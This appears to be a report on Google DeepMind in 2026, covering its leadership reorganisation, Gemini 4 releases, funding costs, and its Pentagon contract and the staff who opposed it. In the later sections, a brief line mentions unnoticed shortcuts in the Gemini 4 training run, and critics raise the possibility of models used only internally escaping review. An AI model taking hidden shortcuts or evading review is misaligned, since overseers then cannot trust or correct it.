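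DeepMind also lost staff. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that the reasons included frustration at being behind, aggressive offers, and the hope of getting rich when rival labs went public. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Some staff resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon. Google said people move regularly between technology companies.

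### The August 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, who had joined DeepMind in 2012, took charge of Gemini, frontier research, and the app and developer teams as senior vice president. Dean left the same day to start a company with Google's backing. Google told Axios that the two moves were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*).

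The engineers who feared the lab would lose its separateness also told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called the loss of a chief executive a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

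Hassabis does not seem to have been forced out. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that nobody had pushed him out, that the change had been at least a year in the making, and that he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive. The Information likewise wrote that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day, and Hassabis himself told staff that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while".

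None of this contradicts the engineers, because a lab can lose independence even when its founder leaves willingly. The formal change was modest, since Hassabis had already answered to Pichai, who had run both Google and Alphabet since 2019. But the lab lost a chief executive who had founded it, had a Nobel Prize, and could have embarrassed Google by resigning. Kavukcuoglu is also Google's chief AI architect, so he is responsible both for running the lab and for getting its models into Google's products. If those two duties conflict, he has less room than Hassabis had to take the lab's side.

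Google's promise of research autonomy is harder to assess because Google did not say what the lab could now decide without Pichai's approval. A useful sign of autonomy would be compute going to a long-range project that Gemini does not need. Hassabis can still argue for such a project, but his role as chair is advisory, and Kavukcuoglu oversees both the research and the product.

### Gemini 4

Google's position improved within two months. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) ranked Google among the top three labs again. Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index and scored 23 points higher than Google's previous large model. On 28 October a stronger version, Carbon, took first place with 59 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon also came second on coding agents, where Google had long done badly,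 three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Carbon led its nearest rivals by only a point or two, and not for long. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index. Google also released Hydrogen and Neon, completing a run of four releases between 13 October and 18 November, by the dates in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google has clearly caught up since August, but it isn't in front.

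The reorganisation probably does not deserve the credit. Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before the change, and eight weeks is very little time to change a large model substantially. Kavukcuoglu may still deserve credit for his work under Hassabis. In an interview with the Financial Times in November, he said that AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors and that this had driven the recent gains, with people still overseeing the process. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "being at the frontier is priority zero". He also said that AGI remained the lab's guiding ambition.

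As Google's supplier, DeepMind has to build models that are practical to run at scale, which a research lab might not need to do. Google first released Carbon only to selected partners and was working on a distilled version, a smaller model trained to imitate the large one, that would be cheap enough to run for a billion users, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). Developers found Carbon two to four times slower than Argon. Kavukcuoglu called Neon, which balances performance against cost, one of the most promising of the four.

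Google is also spending far more on all this than DeepMind ever cost it. Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips that its cloud customers also use. On the day it released Carbon, it reported that its free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, was minus $9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row. Advertising revenue missed forecasts by about $1.4 billion, and the shares fell more than 10% at one point in after-hours trading.

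## What the case says about whether safety-focused labs need revenue

The argument that a safety-focused lab needs revenue starts from costs like Alphabet's. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A lab can shape how safely the world builds advanced AI only if it is at or near the frontier.
2. Staying there costs billions of dollars a year.
3. The money has to come from a parent company, investors, customers or donors.
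4. Whoever pays gains some control over what the lab does.

These premises do not yet show that a lab needs customers. Customers would also have to be a better source of funding than the alternatives, either because nobody else will pay enough or because customers ask for less control in return. The second reason has some merit, since a parent company can replace a lab's managers, while most customers can only stop buying.

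DeepMind's history is mainly evidence about how much it costs to work at the frontier of AI and what a parent company gets for funding that work. It offers little evidence about donor funding, which DeepMind never relied on, or about whether a lab has to be at the frontier to influence AI safety, since DeepMind never tried to do so from anywhere else. Legg's doubts in 2011 about purely abstract safety work carry less weight now that outsiders can experiment on powerful models directly. Hassabis's standing, though earned at the frontier, also seems to have survived a bad year for Google's models. When he proposed a standards body in July 2026, with Gemini 3.5 Pro already late, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly welcomed the idea.

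### How long $5 billion would last

DeepMind's founders meant the $5 billion in their exit plan to last five years. The Next Web reported that OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate of loss, $5 billion would last about six weeks.

| Yardstick | Rate of spending or loss | How long $5 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
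| The founders' exit plan | $1 billion a year | Five years |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion a quarter | Six weeks |
| OpenAI's revenue and loss added together | About $21 billion a quarter | Three weeks |
| Alphabet's expected capital spending, 2026 | About $205 billion a year | Nine days |

OpenAI's revenue plus its loss roughly equals its costs. A lab with no income would have to cover such costs in full, though it would avoid the expense of serving customers. The Alphabet figure is the least comparable to an independent lab's costs, because Alphabet's data centres also run Search, YouTube and a cloud business, and an independent lab could rent machines instead of building them.

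Costs are still rising quickly. Earlier in 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI projected a $14 billion loss for the year. If the two figures measure loss in the same way, the third-quarter loss was more than three-quarters of that amount.

The comparison is unfair to the founders' plan, though. A budget of $1 billion a year would have been generous compared with DeepMind's losses in 2017. Five years of funding from 2018 would have lasted into 2023, after ChatGPT had made investors eager to pay for AI. An independent DeepMind that had built AlphaFold could probably have raised much more. But investors who put in tens of billions expect products, as OpenAI found. Leaving Google might have delayed DeepMind's need for revenue by about five years, and the lab would then have had to build something like Gemini for its own customers.

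### What a rich parent paid for

DeepMind spent nine years under Google before Pichai asked it to build Gemini. It lost money in most of those years, and Alphabet covered the losses. AlphaFold came out of this period and is the best argument for having a wealthy parent company. A lab funded by venture capital would have struggled to justify working on protein structures for years and then giving the results away.

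Hassabis still sees an advantage in Google's wealth. While OpenAI was testing advertisements, Axios asked him at Davos whether he felt pushed to make money from things like advertising. He said the lab did not feel "any immediate pressure" to make hasty decisions.

He also argues that commercial success pays for free science. AlphaFold only partly supports this, because the commercial success that funded it was Google's search advertising. Now that the lab's own work matters commercially, the lab prioritizes Gemini and, according to its researchers, holds back some papers.

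He also argues that customers will reward reliability. This is plausible for businesses that hand work to AI agents, and it gives a lab good reason to fix failures customers can see. The incentive is much weaker for failures they don't notice, like the unmentioned shortcuts in the Gemini 4 training run, or for harm to people who aren't customers. Some customers also want fewer safeguards, and Google signed a contract with one of them in 2026.

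Hassabis told the interviewer Cleo Abram, in Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, that he would have kept AI in the lab for longer. He does not claim that commerce set the right pace, and he can consistently think that the products are useful and that they came too soon. But if he would have waited, Google's funding did not make that possible. Google could be patient until ChatGPT threatened its search business, and after that it needed DeepMind.

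### What became of the ban on military use

Alex Turner, who was a research scientist on the lab's safety team, writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis has described Google's 2014 promise as ruling out any use of the lab's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Legg also signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision.

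Google's own policy moved in the same direction that year. More than 4,600 employees had petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and at least 13 had resigned, by TechSpot's count. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

Google removed both exclusions on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for AI leadership as a reason. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He argued that capable models were now widely available, and that the benefits of any use would have to "substantially outweigh" the risks of harm.

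The wide availability of models is a fair argument that Google couldn't keep AI away from armies by abstaining, but a weaker reason for Google to drop a limit on what its own staff would build. Turner objects to weighing benefits against harms because it leaves every case open, whereas a principle commits people in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* concluded that the promise from the sale "is no more", and suggested that Hassabis's need for computing power gave Google more leverage over him than he might like to admit.

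In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives the most detailed description of the terms. Under the contract, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to follow this wording. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. Legal experts say existing law lets US agencies buy commercial data about Americans and analyse it with AI, so limiting Gemini to "lawful" purposes rules out less than it seems to.

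Google would also find it hard to know whether the Pentagon was respecting the wording. As The Next Web explained, classified systems can be air-gapped, or cut off from outside networks, and Google cannot see the queries or answers on such a system.

It is unclear whether the contract breached the 2014 agreement, since nobody has published that agreement. Google could perhaps argue that Gemini comes from the merged unit and not from DeepMind. The more basic problem is that hardly anyone was left to enforce the promise after the sale. Google owned the company it had made the promise to, and the founder who had negotiated it worked for Google and did not object in public. Hassabis reportedly told staff he was comfortable with Google's position because it made sense to support elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Work in those areas is much easier to defend than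 some of the uses the contract permits.

Google's defence rests on similar grounds. It said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The withdrawal is real evidence of restraint, but such a review works when Google knows what the customer wants to build, and under a contract for any lawful purpose Google mostly won't know that.

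### The staff who objected

L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* reported that more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse the deal. One Google DeepMind researcher told the journalist Nolan that the letter eventually drew around a thousand signatures, far fewer than the Maven petition. Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven, told the journalist that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had since closed many of the internal channels they used to organise.

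In May, London staff began a union drive, the first at a frontier lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides were disagreeing about which employees the union should cover, according to Nolan. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, resigned over the contract, and Turner left on 9 June.

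Unlike the petitioners, Turner had focused on winning over Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge. He reasoned that Google could replace a hundred engineers but would struggle to replace Dean. Turner's longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), describes how he collected about 250 signatures asking Dean to fight the deal. Dean went as far as signing a legal brief in support of Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. The New York Times reported that the brief made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google.

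Turner then wrote a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It included a review body that could only advise Google's leaders, but a yearly report to AI staff would disclose any decision to overrule its advice. He sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment of it. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon before the end of the month.

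Hassabis had come to prefer a seat "at the table" to a formal board. Turner asks what the seat achieved, given that the contract made no binding concession to the people who objected. Mallaby is more sympathetic to Hassabis and suggests that such a seat may be the best comfort available. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the episode a cautionary tale because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that something like this would not happen. Mowshowitz accepts that Pichai may have overruled Hassabis, but blames Hassabis for insisting that the lab's principles had not changed.

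Turner's argument is stronger on the contract. He could not know what Hassabis said to Pichai in private, and he accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. But an insider with influence should be able to get at least one enforceable term on a subject he has cared about since 2014. If Hassabis had come to agree with Google and so did not ask for one, the safeguard depended on him not changing his mind.

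### Whether ownership explains the contract

Google's ownership is a doubtful explanation for why DeepMind lost its ban on military use, because OpenAI and xAI, neither of which Google owned, accepted similar terms before Google did.

OpenAI said its contract kept red lines against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bullock thought the contract gave some guarantee on surveillance that Google's lacked, although OpenAI had published only part of the text. OpenAI also faced more outside pressure. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. NPR (2026) quoted OpenAI defending the agreement as "a workable path" for responsible national security uses. In this case, customers had some influence over a lab they paid for, but they used it only after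 the lab had signed the contract.

Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic's model Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal from defence systems within 180 days.

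Anthropic was therefore defending a much narrower limit than the one DeepMind's founders had obtained. A ban on all military and intelligence use would have ruled out the work Anthropic was already doing for the Pentagon.

Courts have so far disagreed about the punishment. In late August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On that reasoning, a developer's power to restrict its own model can count as a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked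 the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree.

Having its own products probably helped Anthropic refuse, because it had income from other customers during its dispute with the Pentagon. But OpenAI also had other customers, and it signed. So did Google, which was richer than either and could most easily have done without the contract. Money seems to have made refusal affordable but not likely, and the leaders' beliefs probably mattered more. Only one company refused, so it is hard to draw a firmer conclusion.

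Ownership did affect who could make the decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could refuse, whereas Hassabis would have had to persuade Pichai. A government also has more to threaten when a lab belongs to a large company. In a memo to colleagues, Turner predicted that Google would give in, partly because it held many government contracts and faced antitrust cases. An independent DeepMind would not have had to worry about Google's contracts or antitrust cases, but it might have signed anyway, since Hassabis has defended working with governments.

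### A safeguard outside the company

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US standards body with government backing, which would place some of the responsibility for safety outside any one lab. It would be modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation, which a federal agency supervises. The body would cover any company whose models pass certain technical benchmarks. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and the body could later impose stricter requirements or coordinate a slowdown.

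This would address a problem that neither a rich parent company nor loyal customers can solve. A lab that delays a model for safety reasons loses ground to its competitors, but it loses less if they have to delay too.

Critics doubt that the plan is adequate for the danger Hassabis describes. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that it includes no steps to take once testers find that a model is dangerous. Eli Tyre asked whether a company could escape review by using a model only internally, where it might help build more powerful ones. Peter Wildeford warned that the industry could capture such a body, and wanted a government regulator to oversee it.

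The proposal would also do little to restore the limit that DeepMind's founders won in 2014. Testing a model before release can show its capabilities, but the dispute over the Pentagon contract was about how a customer may use it. That customer was the US government, which would also back the standards body.
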